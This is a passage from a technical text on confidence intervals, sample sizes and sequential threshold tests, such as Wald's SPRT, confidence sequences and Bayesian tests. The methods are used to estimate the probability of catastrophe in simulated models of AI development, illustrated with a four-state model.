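The Wald interval extends the same distance above and below 7.4 percent, from 5.78 to 9.02 percent. If p were 5.78 percent, the standard error would be smaller, and the observed share of 7.4 percent would be 2.2 standard errors away, compared with only 1.8 if p were 9.02 percent. The Wilson interval shifts both ends upward so that each is the same number of standard errors from 7.4 percent. Unlike the Wald interval, it also doesn't shrink to a single point when k is zero.

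It is still an approximation, and its coverage can fall below 95 percent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found its coverage mostly within 2.5 percentage points of the nominal 95 percent, with a low of 89 percent at 11 trials and p = 0.95. A correction for whole-number counts raises the coverage. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) listed the corrected version among the methods whose coverage always reaches the stated level. Later that year the same three researchers, with Budde and Hartmanns, classed it as unsound because its coverage falls slightly short at high confidence levels when p is near 0 or 1.

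**The Clopper-Pearson interval** does not use the bell curve. Its lower end is the value of p at which 74 or more catastrophes would have a probability of 2.5 percent, and its upper end is the value at which 74 or fewer would have that probability. Both ends come from the Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. In Python's SciPy library they are `beta.ppf(0.025, 74, 927)` and `beta.ppf(0.975, 75, 926)`, or 5.85 and 9.20 percent.

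The Clopper-Pearson method assumes only that the runs are independent and share the same p. Its coverage never falls below the stated level and often exceeds it, because the count must be a whole number and the method always rounds in the cautious direction, which makes the interval a little wider than necessary. *MCPA* (Böhme, 2019), a paper on estimating how often computer programs misbehave, simulated an experiment of 100 million trials 100,000 times for each of a thousand values of p. The Clopper-Pearson interval covered the true value at least 95 percent of the time for every p. The Wald and Wilson intervals both fell short at extreme values of p, and for an event with a probability of one in 100 million, the Wald interval covered the true value less than 80 percent of the time.

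**The Hoeffding interval** rests on an inequality that Masashi Okamoto proved for proportions in 1959 and Wassily Hoeffding later generalized. The probability that p̂ misses p by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), whatever p is. Let α be the error rate one is willing to accept, which is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. Setting the bound equal to α and solving for ε gives

p̂ ± √(ln(2/α) / 2n).

For 1,000 runs, this confidence interval is the estimate ±4.29 percentage points, regardless of whether 74 runs ended in catastrophe, or 500, or any other number.

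The inequality requires weaker assumptions than the binomial methods. The runs must be independent, but their probabilities of catastrophe can differ, and the outcome can be any score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a population that dies. Someone who only counts catastrophes in identical runs doesn't need this generality but still gets the wide interval.

**The Bayesian interval** starts from a prior distribution for p. If the prior is a Beta(a, b) distribution and k of n runs end in catastrophe, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The 95% interval runs from the posterior's 2.5th percentile to its 97.5th. You can think of a and b as the numbers of catastrophic and safe runs observed before the simulation started. A uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats every value of p as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = 0.5, puts somewhat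 more weight on values near 0 and 1.

Someone who accepts the prior can say that p has a 95 percent probability of lying in this interval. With 1,000 runs, the choice between the two standard priors hardly matters, but a stronger prior can matter a great deal. Someone with a Beta(20, 80) prior, as though they had already seen 20 catastrophes in 100 runs, would get an interval from 7.0 to 10.3 percent from the same simulation and could no longer exclude 10 percent. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for a general system. Brown and colleagues still recommend the Jeffreys interval, on the non-Bayesian grounds that its coverage is good on average.

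### Choosing among them

The first four methods give different answers because they use what is known about k differently. The Wald interval replaces an unknown standard error with an estimate, so it can be too narrow. The Wilson interval avoids that substitution. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities to guarantee its coverage, which makes it slightly wider. The Hoeffding interval does not account for the fact that a share near 7 percent varies much less than a share near 50 percent.

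Statisticians recommend different intervals, mostly because they have different goals. Brown and colleagues suggest the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials and the Agresti-Coull interval for more. In its simplest form, Agresti-Coull adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the normal formula, which gives 5.9 to 9.2 percent for 74 catastrophes. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* considers every analytic option except Wald reasonable and also prefers Agresti-Coull. Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper-Pearson because they want a guarantee that holds for every p.

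The coverage guarantee seems worth having for a catastrophe probability. The Clopper-Pearson interval above is less than a tenth of a percentage point wider than the Wilson interval, and using it removes the need to establish whether p is in a region where the approximation fails.

Existing software may not provide that guarantee. Budde and colleagues compared the default methods of statistical model checkers and found that, of the eight that accept a fixed number of runs, five use a sound method, but three of those five use Okamoto's inequality, which gives needlessly wide intervals. UPPAAL SMC uses Clopper-Pearson when the user fixes the number of runs. PRISM uses an interval based on Student's t distribution, which is similar to the normal approximation. All of these tools report n or can be made to, so a user can always compute the Clopper-Pearson interval separately from k and n.

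### How many runs

The same formulas answer the planning question. Someone chooses a half-width ε, the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval, and solves for n. The Hoeffding formula becomes what model checkers call the Okamoto or Chernoff-Hoeffding rule:

n = ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, this is 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs after rounding up. The number is valid for every p, so a user can calculate it before simulating anything. The normal formula gives

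n = z² × p(1 − p) / ε²,

which for p = 0.0739 is 2,630 runs. The table compares them.

| Half-width (percentage points) | Okamoto, 90% | Okamoto, 95% | Okamoto, 99% | Okamoto, 99.9% | Normal, 95%, p = 0.0739 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 738 | 1,060 | 1,521 | 106 |
| 2 | 3,745 | 4,612 | 6,623 | 9,502 | 658 |
| 1 | 14,979 | 18,445 | 26,492 | 38,005 | 2,630 |
| 0.5 | 59,915 | 73,778 | 105,967 | 152,019 | 10,519 |
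| 0.1 | 1,497,867 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 | 3,800,452 | about 263,000 |

The top entry in the last column is optimistic because 106 runs would produce only about eight catastrophes on average, and the normal approximation is poor for counts that small.

The required number of runs grows much faster with precision than with confidence, because the formula squares ε but takes only the logarithm of α. Cutting the half-width from one percentage point to a tenth of a point takes 100 times as many runs. Moving from 90 to 99 percent confidence also cuts the permitted error rate to a tenth, but it raises the Okamoto count by only 77 percent. Under the normal formula, the same step multiplies the count by about 2.5, from 1,852 to 4,542 runs.

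Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra runs, which helps when someone wants several answers from one set of runs, such as the probability of catastrophe within each of 20 horizons. If each interval has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, on average one of the 20 will be. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to divide the permitted error probability among the intervals. With α = 0.0025 for each of the 20, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5 percent, and the Okamoto rule for a half-width of one percentage point requires 33,424 runs, less than twice the number for a single answer.

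The Okamoto rule gives 18,445 runs and the normal formula gives 2,630 because they use different variances and multipliers. Both formulas multiply a variance by a multiplier and divide by ε². The Okamoto rule assumes the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, 0.25, which occurs at p = 0.5. The four-state model's variance is 0.0685, which accounts for a factor of 3.65. The multiplier is 2 × ln(2/α), or 7.38, in the Okamoto rule and z², or 3.84, in the normal formula, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1.92. The Okamoto multiplier is larger because its inequality holds for every p and every n.

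The difference is unimportant for a fast simulator, since a laptop can do 18,445 runs of the four-state model almost instantly. But the drone simulator described earlier takes two minutes per run, so 18,445 runs would take nearly 26 days, while 2,630 would take less than four.

However, the smaller number depends on p, which the user does not know in advance. With Clopper-Pearson, the user can plan for the worst case, because Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that for a given number of runs the interval is widest when exactly half of them succeed. For a half-width of one percentage point at 95 percent confidence, Budde and colleagues give the worst-case requirement as 9,701 runs, about half of what the Okamoto rule requires. If the true p is small, the interval will be narrower than planned. With 9,701 runs of the four-state model, for example, the half-width would be about half a percentage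 point.

A user with a rough estimate of p can make a better choice of how many runs to do. Böhme uses a formula that takes a first guess at p and gives the number of runs at which a Clopper-Pearson interval should reach a given half-width. For p = 0.0739 it gives about 2,730 runs, only 100 more than the normal-approximation formula.

Budde and colleagues also describe a sound two-stage method for getting the guess from the model itself. The user first computes a rough interval for p, which uses up part of the permitted error, then calculates how many further runs would be enough for whichever value in that interval requires the most. Suppose the first stage is the 1,000 runs with 74 catastrophes, and it uses one percentage point of the permitted 5 percent error. The 99 percent Clopper-Pearson interval has an upper end of 9.8 percent. With the remaining 4 percent of error, and p assumed to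 be 9.8 percent, the second stage needs about 3,800 new runs. The total is about 4,800, half the worst-case number.

The advantage over the Okamoto rule shrinks as p gets closer to one half. Suppose a more dangerous model produced 9,269 catastrophes in 31,883 runs, or about 29 percent. The 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval would go from 28.57 to 29.57 percent, a half-width of 0.5 percentage points. The Okamoto rule would require 73,778 runs for the same half-width, about 2.3 times as many. For the four-state model, it requires about seven times as many runs as the normal formula.

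These calculations assume that the user fixes the number of runs either in advance or after a separate first stage. Checking the interval after every run and stopping once it looks narrow enough invalidates the coverage guarantee, even for Clopper-Pearson intervals. The next section explains how to stop early and keep the guarantee. The half-widths are also absolute, so an error of one percentage point is tolerable when p is 7 percent but makes the estimate useless when p is 0.1 percent. The section on rare catastrophes addresses this problem.

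### When no run ends in catastrophe

A simulation can easily produce no catastrophes at all. The estimate is then zero, but p may not be. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this chance is still at least α is

1 − α^(1/n),

and this is an upper bound on p at confidence level 1 − α. For 95 percent, ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Medical researchers know this as the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial. After 1,000 safe runs, the exact bound is 0.299 percent and the rule of three gives 0.3 percent.

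Turning the bound around gives the number of safe runs needed to support a claim at 95 percent confidence.

| Claim about p | Safe runs needed, with no catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below one in a million | about 3 million |

When no run ends in catastrophe, a bound ten times tighter takes only ten times as many runs, because a count of zero is unlikely unless p is close to zero. The width of the Hoeffding interval doesn't depend on the count, so its upper end is still 4.3 percent after 1,000 safe runs. The gap between the two bounds grows with n. Böhme gives the example of Netflix, whose systems handled about 86.4 billion requests a day in 2018. If none of a day's requests exposed a security flaw, the zero-count bound at 99 percent confidence would be 5.3 × 10^−11 per request, while the Hoeffding bound would be about 100,000 times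 as large.

Twenty-nine runs without a catastrophe do not show that catastrophe is unlikely in the model. In the four-state model, where p is 7.39 percent, about 11 percent of experiments with 29 runs contain no catastrophe. Experimenters who got this result could correctly report that p is below 10 percent, but a thirtieth run would still have a 7.39 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

The rule of three gives only an upper bound, so all of the permitted error is on one side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allots half of the error to the lower end even when k is zero, so its upper end is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. Either is legitimate, but the user has to choose before seeing the results. Someone who reports the two-sided interval when catastrophes occur and 3/n when none do will be wrong more than 5 percent of the time for some values of p. For example, the error rate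 is about 6 percent when the expected number of catastrophes is just above three. A user who only wants to know how large p might be can use a one-sided bound throughout. For 74 catastrophes in 1,000 runs, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is 8.9 percent, while the upper end of the two-sided interval is 9.2 percent.

As a single best guess after n safe runs, Böhme uses Laplace's estimate, 1/(n + 2), which is the mean of the posterior distribution under a uniform prior. For 1,000 safe runs, it is about 0.1 percent. Unlike an estimate of zero, it leaves some probability for an event that has not happened yet.

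### Independent runs

Every formula in this section assumes that the runs are independent. The binomial methods also assume that each run has the same probability of catastrophe. The user of a simulation can ensure both conditions, but neither holds automatically.

Simulators draw their random numbers from a generator, an algorithm that produces a long sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The sequence looks random, but the seed completely determines it. Two runs with the same seed are therefore identical, and the second adds no information.

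This mistake is easy to make when several processors share the work. Suppose ten processors each simulate the four-state model 100 times, and all ten start with the same seed. They produce the same 100 runs ten times. If 8 of the 100 end in catastrophe, the user counts 80 catastrophes in 1,000 runs and computes an interval about a third as wide as it should be. A 95 percent interval computed this way would contain p only about 55 percent of the time. More copies would make the interval even narrower and reduce its coverage further.

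A partial overlap is harder to notice. If one processor's sequence begins partway through another's, their runs may use many of the same random numbers without being identical. The usual safeguard is to start from one recorded seed, use the software library to split it into a separate stream for each processor, and never restart a stream during the experiment. Recording the seed also lets other people reproduce the runs exactly. To check the result, they should use a new seed, since the old one will produce the same count.

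Runs can also influence one another when the model carries its state from one run to the next. If a simulated laboratory keeps the capability it reached in the previous run, or a regulator keeps what it has learned, the next run no longer begins in the specified starting state. Böhme recommends treating such a sequence as one long history with many transitions and checking it with a model checker. If the question is about separate ten-year histories, resetting everything before each run is simpler. Böhme also mentions statistical tests for dependence, such as the turning point test, which counts how often a series changes direction. Such a test may detect state carried between runs, but it would probably miss the ten processors with the same seed, because each block of 100 runs looks random by itself.

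Finally, the user has to count every run that was started. If the program crashes or exceeds a time limit in 5 percent of runs and the user drops them, the remaining runs estimate the probability of catastrophe only among histories that the program finishes. In a model where long races are dangerous and slow to simulate, that probability is too low. A cautious user can count every unfinished run as a catastrophe when computing an upper bound. With 74 catastrophes among 950 finished runs and 50 unfinished ones, this gives 124 catastrophes in 1,000 runs, which no longer supports the claim that p is below 10 percent.

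## Testing whether the probability is under ten percent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example of a statistical argument in such a case. In it, an organisation accepts risk scores below 0.25. Testing and field data give a new AI system a score of 0.18, so the organisation considers it acceptable for deployment.

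The example omits the number of trials, which the conclusion depends on. Suppose the score is a failure rate. A system with a true rate of exactly 0.25 would score 0.18 or lower in 16 percent of experiments with 50 trials, but in fewer than one in 5,000 experiments with 500 trials. Lee and colleagues list confidence bounds among the tools of statistical reasoning, and one of their templates asks for a confidence interval, so the example falls short of their own advice.

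Simulated models of AI development have the same problem. If the true catastrophe probability is 12 percent, 100 runs give an estimate below 10 percent in about 23 percent of experiments. More runs make this error less common, but if the true probability is exactly 10 percent, the estimate falls below 10 percent about half the time, regardless of the number of runs. A test is therefore a rule, fixed before the runs begin, that determines the conclusion from the results and limits how often that conclusion is wrong. Simply comparing the estimate with the threshold doesn't provide that limit.

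### The burden of proof

The test can wrongly conclude that p is under 10 percent (a false pass) or that it is not (a false fail). Sources usually call the two error rates α and β but differ on which is which. Legay and Delahaye's overview uses α for the chance of a false pass, while Bulychev and colleagues use it for the chance of a false fail. Anyone setting different limits for the two errors needs to know which convention the software follows.

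The burden of proof depends on whether a model passes when its catastrophe probability, p, is shown to be under 10 percent or when p is not shown to be over 10 percent. Under the first rule, a model passes only if, for every p of 10 percent or more, results at least as good as those observed would have a probability of at most 5 percent. Under the second, it fails only if, for every p of 10 percent or less, results at least as bad as those observed would have a probability of at most 5 percent.

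With 20 runs, no model can pass under the first rule, even if no run ends in catastrophe, because a model with a true p of 10 percent would produce that result 12 percent of the time. Under the second rule, a model passes with as many as four catastrophes in 20 runs, so a model with a true p of 20 percent passes 63 percent of the time. With only one run, every model passes under the second rule, so a laboratory that had to satisfy only that rule would do best to run as few simulations as possible.

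For a catastrophe probability, the first rule seems the better default, because missing evidence counts against the model. It also works for someone who has only a fixed set of finished runs. Legay and Delahaye point out that someone who cannot add runs cannot choose both error rates, but can still report how improbable the results would be if p were at the threshold. For example, if p were 10 percent, the probability of 12 or fewer catastrophes in 200 runs would be about 3 percent. Legay and Delahaye also report that Younes found an error in Sen and colleagues' published method for recorded runs and proposed a replacement.

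### Twenty-nine clean runs

The simplest test that meets the first rule is to do 29 runs and pass the model only if none ends in catastrophe. The number of runs comes from the zero-count formula in the previous section. A model with p at 10 percent or above passes at most 4.7 percent of the time.

This test is cheap, but it fails most of the models that deserve to pass. The probability of passing is (1 − p)^29:

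| True p | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 75% |
| 2% | 56% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 7.39% (four-state model) | 11% |
| 10% | 4.7% |

A test's power is the chance that it passes a model that meets the threshold. For the four-state model, the power is 11 percent, so the test wrongly fails it about eight times out of nine. A model would need a p below about 0.18 percent to pass 95 percent of the time.

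The four-state model passes more often if the test is longer and allows a few catastrophes, but its chance of passing rises slowly with the number of runs. A limit of one catastrophe in 46 runs gives almost the same protection against a false pass, and the model then passes 14 percent of the time. With a limit of five in 103 runs, it passes 22 percent of the time. Raising its chance of passing to 95 percent takes about 1,250 runs, because its catastrophe probability of 7.39 percent is fairly close to 10 percent.

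All-clean tests suit people who want no failures at all and can change the system when they find one. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) uses one to produce controllers for simulated robots. Its algorithm optimises a controller on a set of scenarios and then tests it on new random ones. Any scenario in which the controller breaks a safety rule or misses its performance target is a counterexample, which the algorithm adds to the set before optimising again. It stops when a whole round of these tests produces no counterexamples. The algorithm then certifies, with 99 percent confidence, that the probability of a counterexample is at most 1 percent.

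With these settings, a single test that passes only if no run has a violation needs 459 runs. Curcio and colleagues report that each verified controller had to pass well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios. They also say their controller guarantees that a simulated humanoid never falls, but the certificate allows violations in up to 1 percent of scenarios.

Curcio and colleagues also checked 25 controllers that other developers had trained, and only 6 passed. Some of the other 19 may still have met the 1 percent limit, because one counterexample was enough to fail. A controller that breaks a rule in one of every 1,000 scenarios would complete 1,000 runs without a violation only 37 percent of the time. This strictness is useful to an engineer, since each counterexample shows what to fix. But catastrophes are part of what a model of AI development predicts, and a modeller who adjusted the model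 until they disappeared would learn nothing about p.

### Why the threshold needs a margin

No fixed number of runs can give a test that passes nearly every model with p below 10 percent and fails nearly every model with p at or above it. The probability of passing changes smoothly with p, so if it is at most 5 percent at p = 0.10, it is also low for values of p just below 0.10. The closer together two values are, the more runs it takes to tell them apart. Separating 9.9 percent from 10.1 percent with both error rates at 5 percent takes about 243,500 runs.

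The standard solution is an indifference region, a band around the threshold within which the user accepts either verdict. If the region extends from 0.08 to 0.12, the test has to pass a model with p at or below 0.08 at least 95 percent of the time and fail a model with p at or above 0.12 at least 95 percent of the time. There is no guarantee on the verdict when p is between those values.

A fixed test now needs a number of runs n and a limit c on the number of catastrophes. Legay and Delahaye describe a search by Younes for the smallest suitable n. The normal approximation gives a good first guess:

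n = [1.645 × (√(0.08 × 0.92) + √(0.12 × 0.88)) / 0.04]² ≈ 601.

Here 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves 5 percent in one tail, and 0.04 is the width of the region. Because catastrophes come in whole numbers, the exact test needs slightly more runs. With 614 runs and a limit of 60 catastrophes, both error rates are just under 5 percent. The four-state model passes this test about 99 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the test that requires 29 clean runs.

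Part of this improvement comes from relaxing the claim. The test now limits the chance of a wrong pass only for models with p at or above 12 percent. A model with p at 11 percent is over the threshold but still passes about 18 percent of the time. Showing that p is below 10 percent requires placing the whole region below the threshold, for example from 0.08 to 0.10, and the fixed test then takes about 2,200 runs. UPPAAL-SMC has separate settings for the margins above and below the threshold, so the user can choose either arrangement.

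A regulator should therefore ask where the region lies, as well as what the error rates are. "Under ten percent, with 5 percent error" could describe both tests, but only the second limits the chance of passing a model whose catastrophe probability is 11 percent.

### Wald's sequential test

A fixed test often continues after the answer is clear. In the plan with 614 runs, the 61st catastrophe settles the verdict, which happens after about 500 runs on average if p is 0.12. In a sequential test, we check the results after every run and stop as soon as they are decisive.

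The best-known sequential test is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War. *Statistical Model Checking for Biological Applications* (2014) credits Younes and Simmons with bringing it into model checking. The test compares how probable the runs so far would be under two values of p, the ends of the indifference region.

After n runs with k catastrophes, the observed sequence has probability 0.12^k × 0.88^(n − k) if p is 0.12, and 0.08^k × 0.92^(n − k) if p is 0.08. The ratio of the two is

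(0.12 / 0.08)^k × (0.88 / 0.92)^(n − k).

*A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (2011) gives the same ratio for any threshold and any margin. Taking logarithms turns the products into a running score:

score = 0.4055 × k − 0.0445 × (n − k).

The score starts at zero. Each catastrophe adds ln(0.12/0.08), or 0.4055, and each safe run subtracts 0.0445, so one catastrophe cancels about nine safe runs. The score tends to rise if more than 9.88 percent of runs end in catastrophe and to fall if fewer do.

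The test fails the model when the score reaches ln 19, or 2.944, and passes it when the score reaches −2.944. The number 19 is 0.95/0.05, and the reason for using it is fairly simple. Consider every sequence of runs that ends in a fail. Each is at least 19 times as probable under p = 0.12 as under p = 0.08. Adding up all of these sequences gives

P(fail if p = 0.12) ≥ 19 × P(fail if p = 0.08).

The left side cannot be more than 1, so the probability of a false fail at p = 0.08 is at most 1/19, or 5.3 percent. By the same argument, the probability of a false pass at p = 0.12 is at most 5.3 percent. Adding the two inequalities shows that the two error rates sum to at most 10 percent, so they cannot both be 5.3 percent.

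For unequal error rates, the boundaries on the ratio are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). The actual error rates tend to be lower than their guaranteed limits because the ratio usually jumps a little past a boundary. Legay and Delahaye give an example from Younes that compares 0.5 with 0.3, with target error rates of 20 and 10 percent. The guaranteed limits are 22.2 and 12.5 percent, but in 10,000 simulated tests the rates were 17.5 and 8.2 percent. Anyone who programs the test from Legay and Delahaye's overview should check whether the verdicts are reversed, because the text accepts the higher probability when the ratio favours the lower one.

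Nobody needs to calculate a logarithm during the test, because the boundaries translate into counts.

| Catastrophes so far | Passes at run | Fails if they have all occurred by run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | – |
| 5 | 117 | – |
| 10 | 168 | 34 |
| 20 | 269 | 136 |
| 40 | 472 | 338 |

A model can thus pass after 67 runs at the earliest, if none of them produces a catastrophe. This minimum is higher than 29 because the test must also be able to pass acceptable models that produce some catastrophes.

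The average length of the test depends on how fast the score drifts. If p is 0.08, the average change per run is 0.08 × 0.4055 − 0.92 × 0.0445, which is −0.00846. The test ends near −2.944 in 95 percent of cases and near +2.944 in the rest, so the average final score is −2.65. Dividing −2.65 by −0.00846 gives 313 runs. When p is near 0.0988, the score has no drift and reaches a boundary only through random fluctuation. The average length is then 2.944² divided by 0.0180, the variance of the change per run, which gives about 481 runs.

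| True p | Average number of runs | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0739 (four-state model) | about 250 | 98% |
| 0.08 | about 310 | 95% |
| 0.0988 | about 480 | 50% |
| 0.12 | about 280 | 5% |

These figures leave out the jumps past the boundary, which lengthen the test by a few percent. Even so, the sequential test takes about half as many runs as the fixed one at either end of the region. According to *SReach* (2014), a paper on a model checker that offers several of these tests, Wald's test needs the fewest runs on average of any sequential test. This is true at the two probabilities being compared, among tests with the same error rates, but not necessarily at probabilities in between.

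The required number of runs grows with the inverse square of the region's width. If the region shrinks to 0.09–0.11, a model at the lower end takes about 1,225 runs on average instead of 313. The stricter region from 0.08 to 0.10 is also practical, since the four-state model passes that test about 99 percent of the time, after about 750 runs on average.

The test has no maximum length, which *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses with Confidence Limits* (2010) calls an unpleasant feature. It ends with probability 1, but when p is near 0.0988, about a tenth of tests take more than 1,000 runs. A user with a limited budget can set a maximum number of runs and count an unfinished test as a fail. This increases the chance of a false fail but not of a false pass.

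The test also returns a verdict when p lies inside the indifference region, but that verdict means little. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (2022) says that Wald's test cannot decide the original question there. The user gets no warning of this, because a pass from a model at 10 percent looks the same as a pass from a model at 2 percent, except that it usually takes longer.

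Running the simulations on several processors can also bias the test. In many models, histories that end in catastrophe stop early, so they take less time to simulate. If the test uses results in the order they arrive, the first results will contain too many catastrophes, and the test may fail a safe model. The test should use results in the order the runs started.

### Stopping when the result looks good

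Ordinary confidence intervals, unlike Wald's boundaries, do not account for checking the results repeatedly. Suppose p is exactly 10 percent and someone computes a 95 percent interval after every 100 runs, using all the runs so far. Each interval has about a 5 percent chance of missing p. The chance that at least one misses is about 19 percent over ten checks (1,000 runs) and about 37 percent over 100 checks (10,000 runs).

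In about half of these misses, the whole interval is below 10 percent. A person who stops the first time this happens would pass this model in 2.5 percent of experiments with a single look, nearly 10 percent with ten looks, and about 19 percent with 100. Each interval is correct for its own number of runs, and the error comes from using the results to choose which interval to report.

If the number of runs has no limit, a misleading interval is certain to appear eventually. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* explains this with the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far an average strays from its true value. The standard error shrinks as runs accumulate, but the distance between the estimate and p eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the standard error, whether 1.96 or 5.

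According to the same paper, most published methods for statistical model checking of decision processes with unknown transition probabilities make this mistake too. These methods compute intervals, check whether the result is precise enough, and collect more data if it is not, allowing the full error probability again each time. The criticism does not apply to a threshold test with a fixed number of runs or to Wald's sequential test.

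A confidence sequence fixes this problem because, with probability at least 95 percent, its intervals for all n contain p simultaneously. An ordinary 95 percent interval has that probability of containing p only for each n chosen in advance. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the difference as moving "for all" inside the probability statement. With a confidence sequence, the user can stop for any reason, including that the result looks good, and the 95 percent guarantee still holds.

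*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, gives a very simple construction. It divides the permitted error probability δ among all possible numbers of runs, so that the interval after n runs gets

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

These shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. Each interval is the Hoeffding interval from the previous section with δₙ in place of δ. To certify that p is below 10 percent, we stop sampling when the upper end of the interval falls below 0.10.

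Allowing the test to stop after any run makes the interval much wider in this version. After 1,000 runs, it extends 9.5 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary Hoeffding interval. The four-state model would need about 17,400 runs to pass.

Looking at the results less often and using a tighter interval considerably reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose the user looks after 500 runs, then after 1,000, 2,000 and so on, doubling each time. The first look uses half of the permitted 5 percent error, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. With exact binomial probabilities, the model passes if it has at most 36 catastrophes at the first look, 78 at the second or 166 at the third. The four-state model passes at the first look in about 48 percent of experiments and by the third in about 95 percent. A model with p at or above 10 percent has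 at most a 5 percent chance of ever passing.

This test has no indifference region. No test with a fixed number of runs can separate values arbitrarily close to the threshold, but here the number of runs is open-ended. *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2014) makes the same point for correlated samples and offers a sequential test without an indifference region, in which the number of samples grows by a constant factor from one check to the next. The closer p is to the threshold, the longer such a test takes. If p is slightly under 10 percent, the test may need millions of runs, and if p is exactly 10 percent, it will probably never reach a verdict.

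More refined confidence sequences account for the overlap between looks, since the results after 1,000 runs include the results after 500. The paper on decision processes adapted several of these sequences to model checking. Together with other changes to the algorithm, they reduced the number of samples 50-fold on average compared with the previous best method. That was for a harder problem, in which the program has to learn each transition probability, so we should not expect the same gain when counting catastrophes.

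Wald's test typically needs fewer simulation runs than a confidence sequence when the test is planned in advance and an indifference region is acceptable. A confidence sequence suits someone who wants to watch the estimate, may want to test a different threshold later, or does not know when the computing time will run out.

### Bayesian tests

A Bayesian test starts from a prior distribution for p and calculates how the runs change the odds that p is below the threshold. *Statistical Model Checking for Biological Applications* credits Jha and colleagues with introducing this approach to statistical model checking in 2009. Their test computes a Bayes factor after each run and stops when it is large enough. The Bayes factor is

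(average probability of the results if p < 0.10) / (average probability of the results if p ≥ 0.10),

where the prior determines the weight of each value of p in the two averages. Multiplying the odds before the simulation by the Bayes factor gives the odds afterwards. If both hypotheses start with a probability of one half, a Bayes factor of 19 raises the probability that p is below 10 percent to 95 percent.

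Wald's test is a special case in which the prior allows only two values, such as 0.08 and 0.12, and makes them equally probable. The general test does not require choosing two values. Its length grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between p and the threshold, so the test ends quickly for a very safe or very dangerous model.

The conclusion depends on the prior, especially when there are few runs. The table shows how many runs without a catastrophe it takes before the posterior probability that p is below 10 percent reaches 95 percent.

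| Prior | Mean of the prior | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 18 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 28 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 37 |
| Beta(20, 80) | 20% | about 175 |

The last two priors have the same mean, but Beta(20, 80) is much stronger, so it takes many more clean runs to outweigh. The Jeffreys prior requires the fewest clean runs because it puts a lot of weight on values very close to zero.

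A hypothesis can also have a large Bayes factor in its favor and still be only moderately probable. Under the uniform prior, p has a 10 percent chance of being below 0.10 before the simulation. Ten clean runs produce a Bayes factor of 19.7 but raise that chance only to 69 percent. If the user instead gives the two hypotheses equal odds and spreads each one's probability evenly over its range, the same ten runs raise the chance to 95 percent, and the test stops with a pass.

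Those ten clean runs are weak evidence against p being near the threshold. The chance of ten clean runs is 35 percent if p is exactly 10 percent, and 28 percent if p is 12 percent. The test still looks reliable under its prior, which treats all values of p as equally plausible, because most values between 10 and 100 percent are so high that ten clean runs are almost impossible. Averaged over that range, the chance is only about 3 percent. That could satisfy someone who really holds that prior, but it should not satisfy a regulator who worries about models at 12 or 15 percent.

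*SReach* argues that Bayes factors are preferable because they can provide evidence for a hypothesis as well as against it, and because ordinary significance tests reject too readily when samples are very large. It also offers a Bayes factor test with an indifference region. The objection about large samples is weaker for a threshold test whose error rates and indifference region the user has fixed in advance, since large samples then make both kinds of error rarer outside the region.

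Stopping early does not invalidate the Bayesian calculation for someone who accepts the prior, because the posterior depends on the runs observed and not on the reason for stopping. Unlike Wald's test and confidence sequences, however, the calculation doesn't guarantee a limit on how often a model with a particular p above the threshold will pass. A developer who chooses the prior can also influence whether the model passes, even with the same runs, so a regulator who accepts a Bayesian test would want to agree on the prior before the simulation starts and to receive n and k along with the result.

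## When catastrophe is too rare to appear in ordinary runs

Suppose a model has a catastrophe probability of one in a million. In about 90 percent of experiments with 100,000 runs, no run ends in catastrophe and the estimate is zero. That estimate is off by only one in a million, but this error is as large as the true probability, so the error for rare catastrophes has to be measured relative to the probability itself.

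### Relative error

Crude Monte Carlo, the method of the previous sections, samples runs with the model's own probabilities. Dividing its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), by p gives the relative error,

√((1 − p) / (np)).

For 1,000 runs of the four-state model, this is 11 percent. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives the same formula for a single run and notes that the value grows without limit as p approaches zero. Some papers, including *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), use the name for the square of this quantity.

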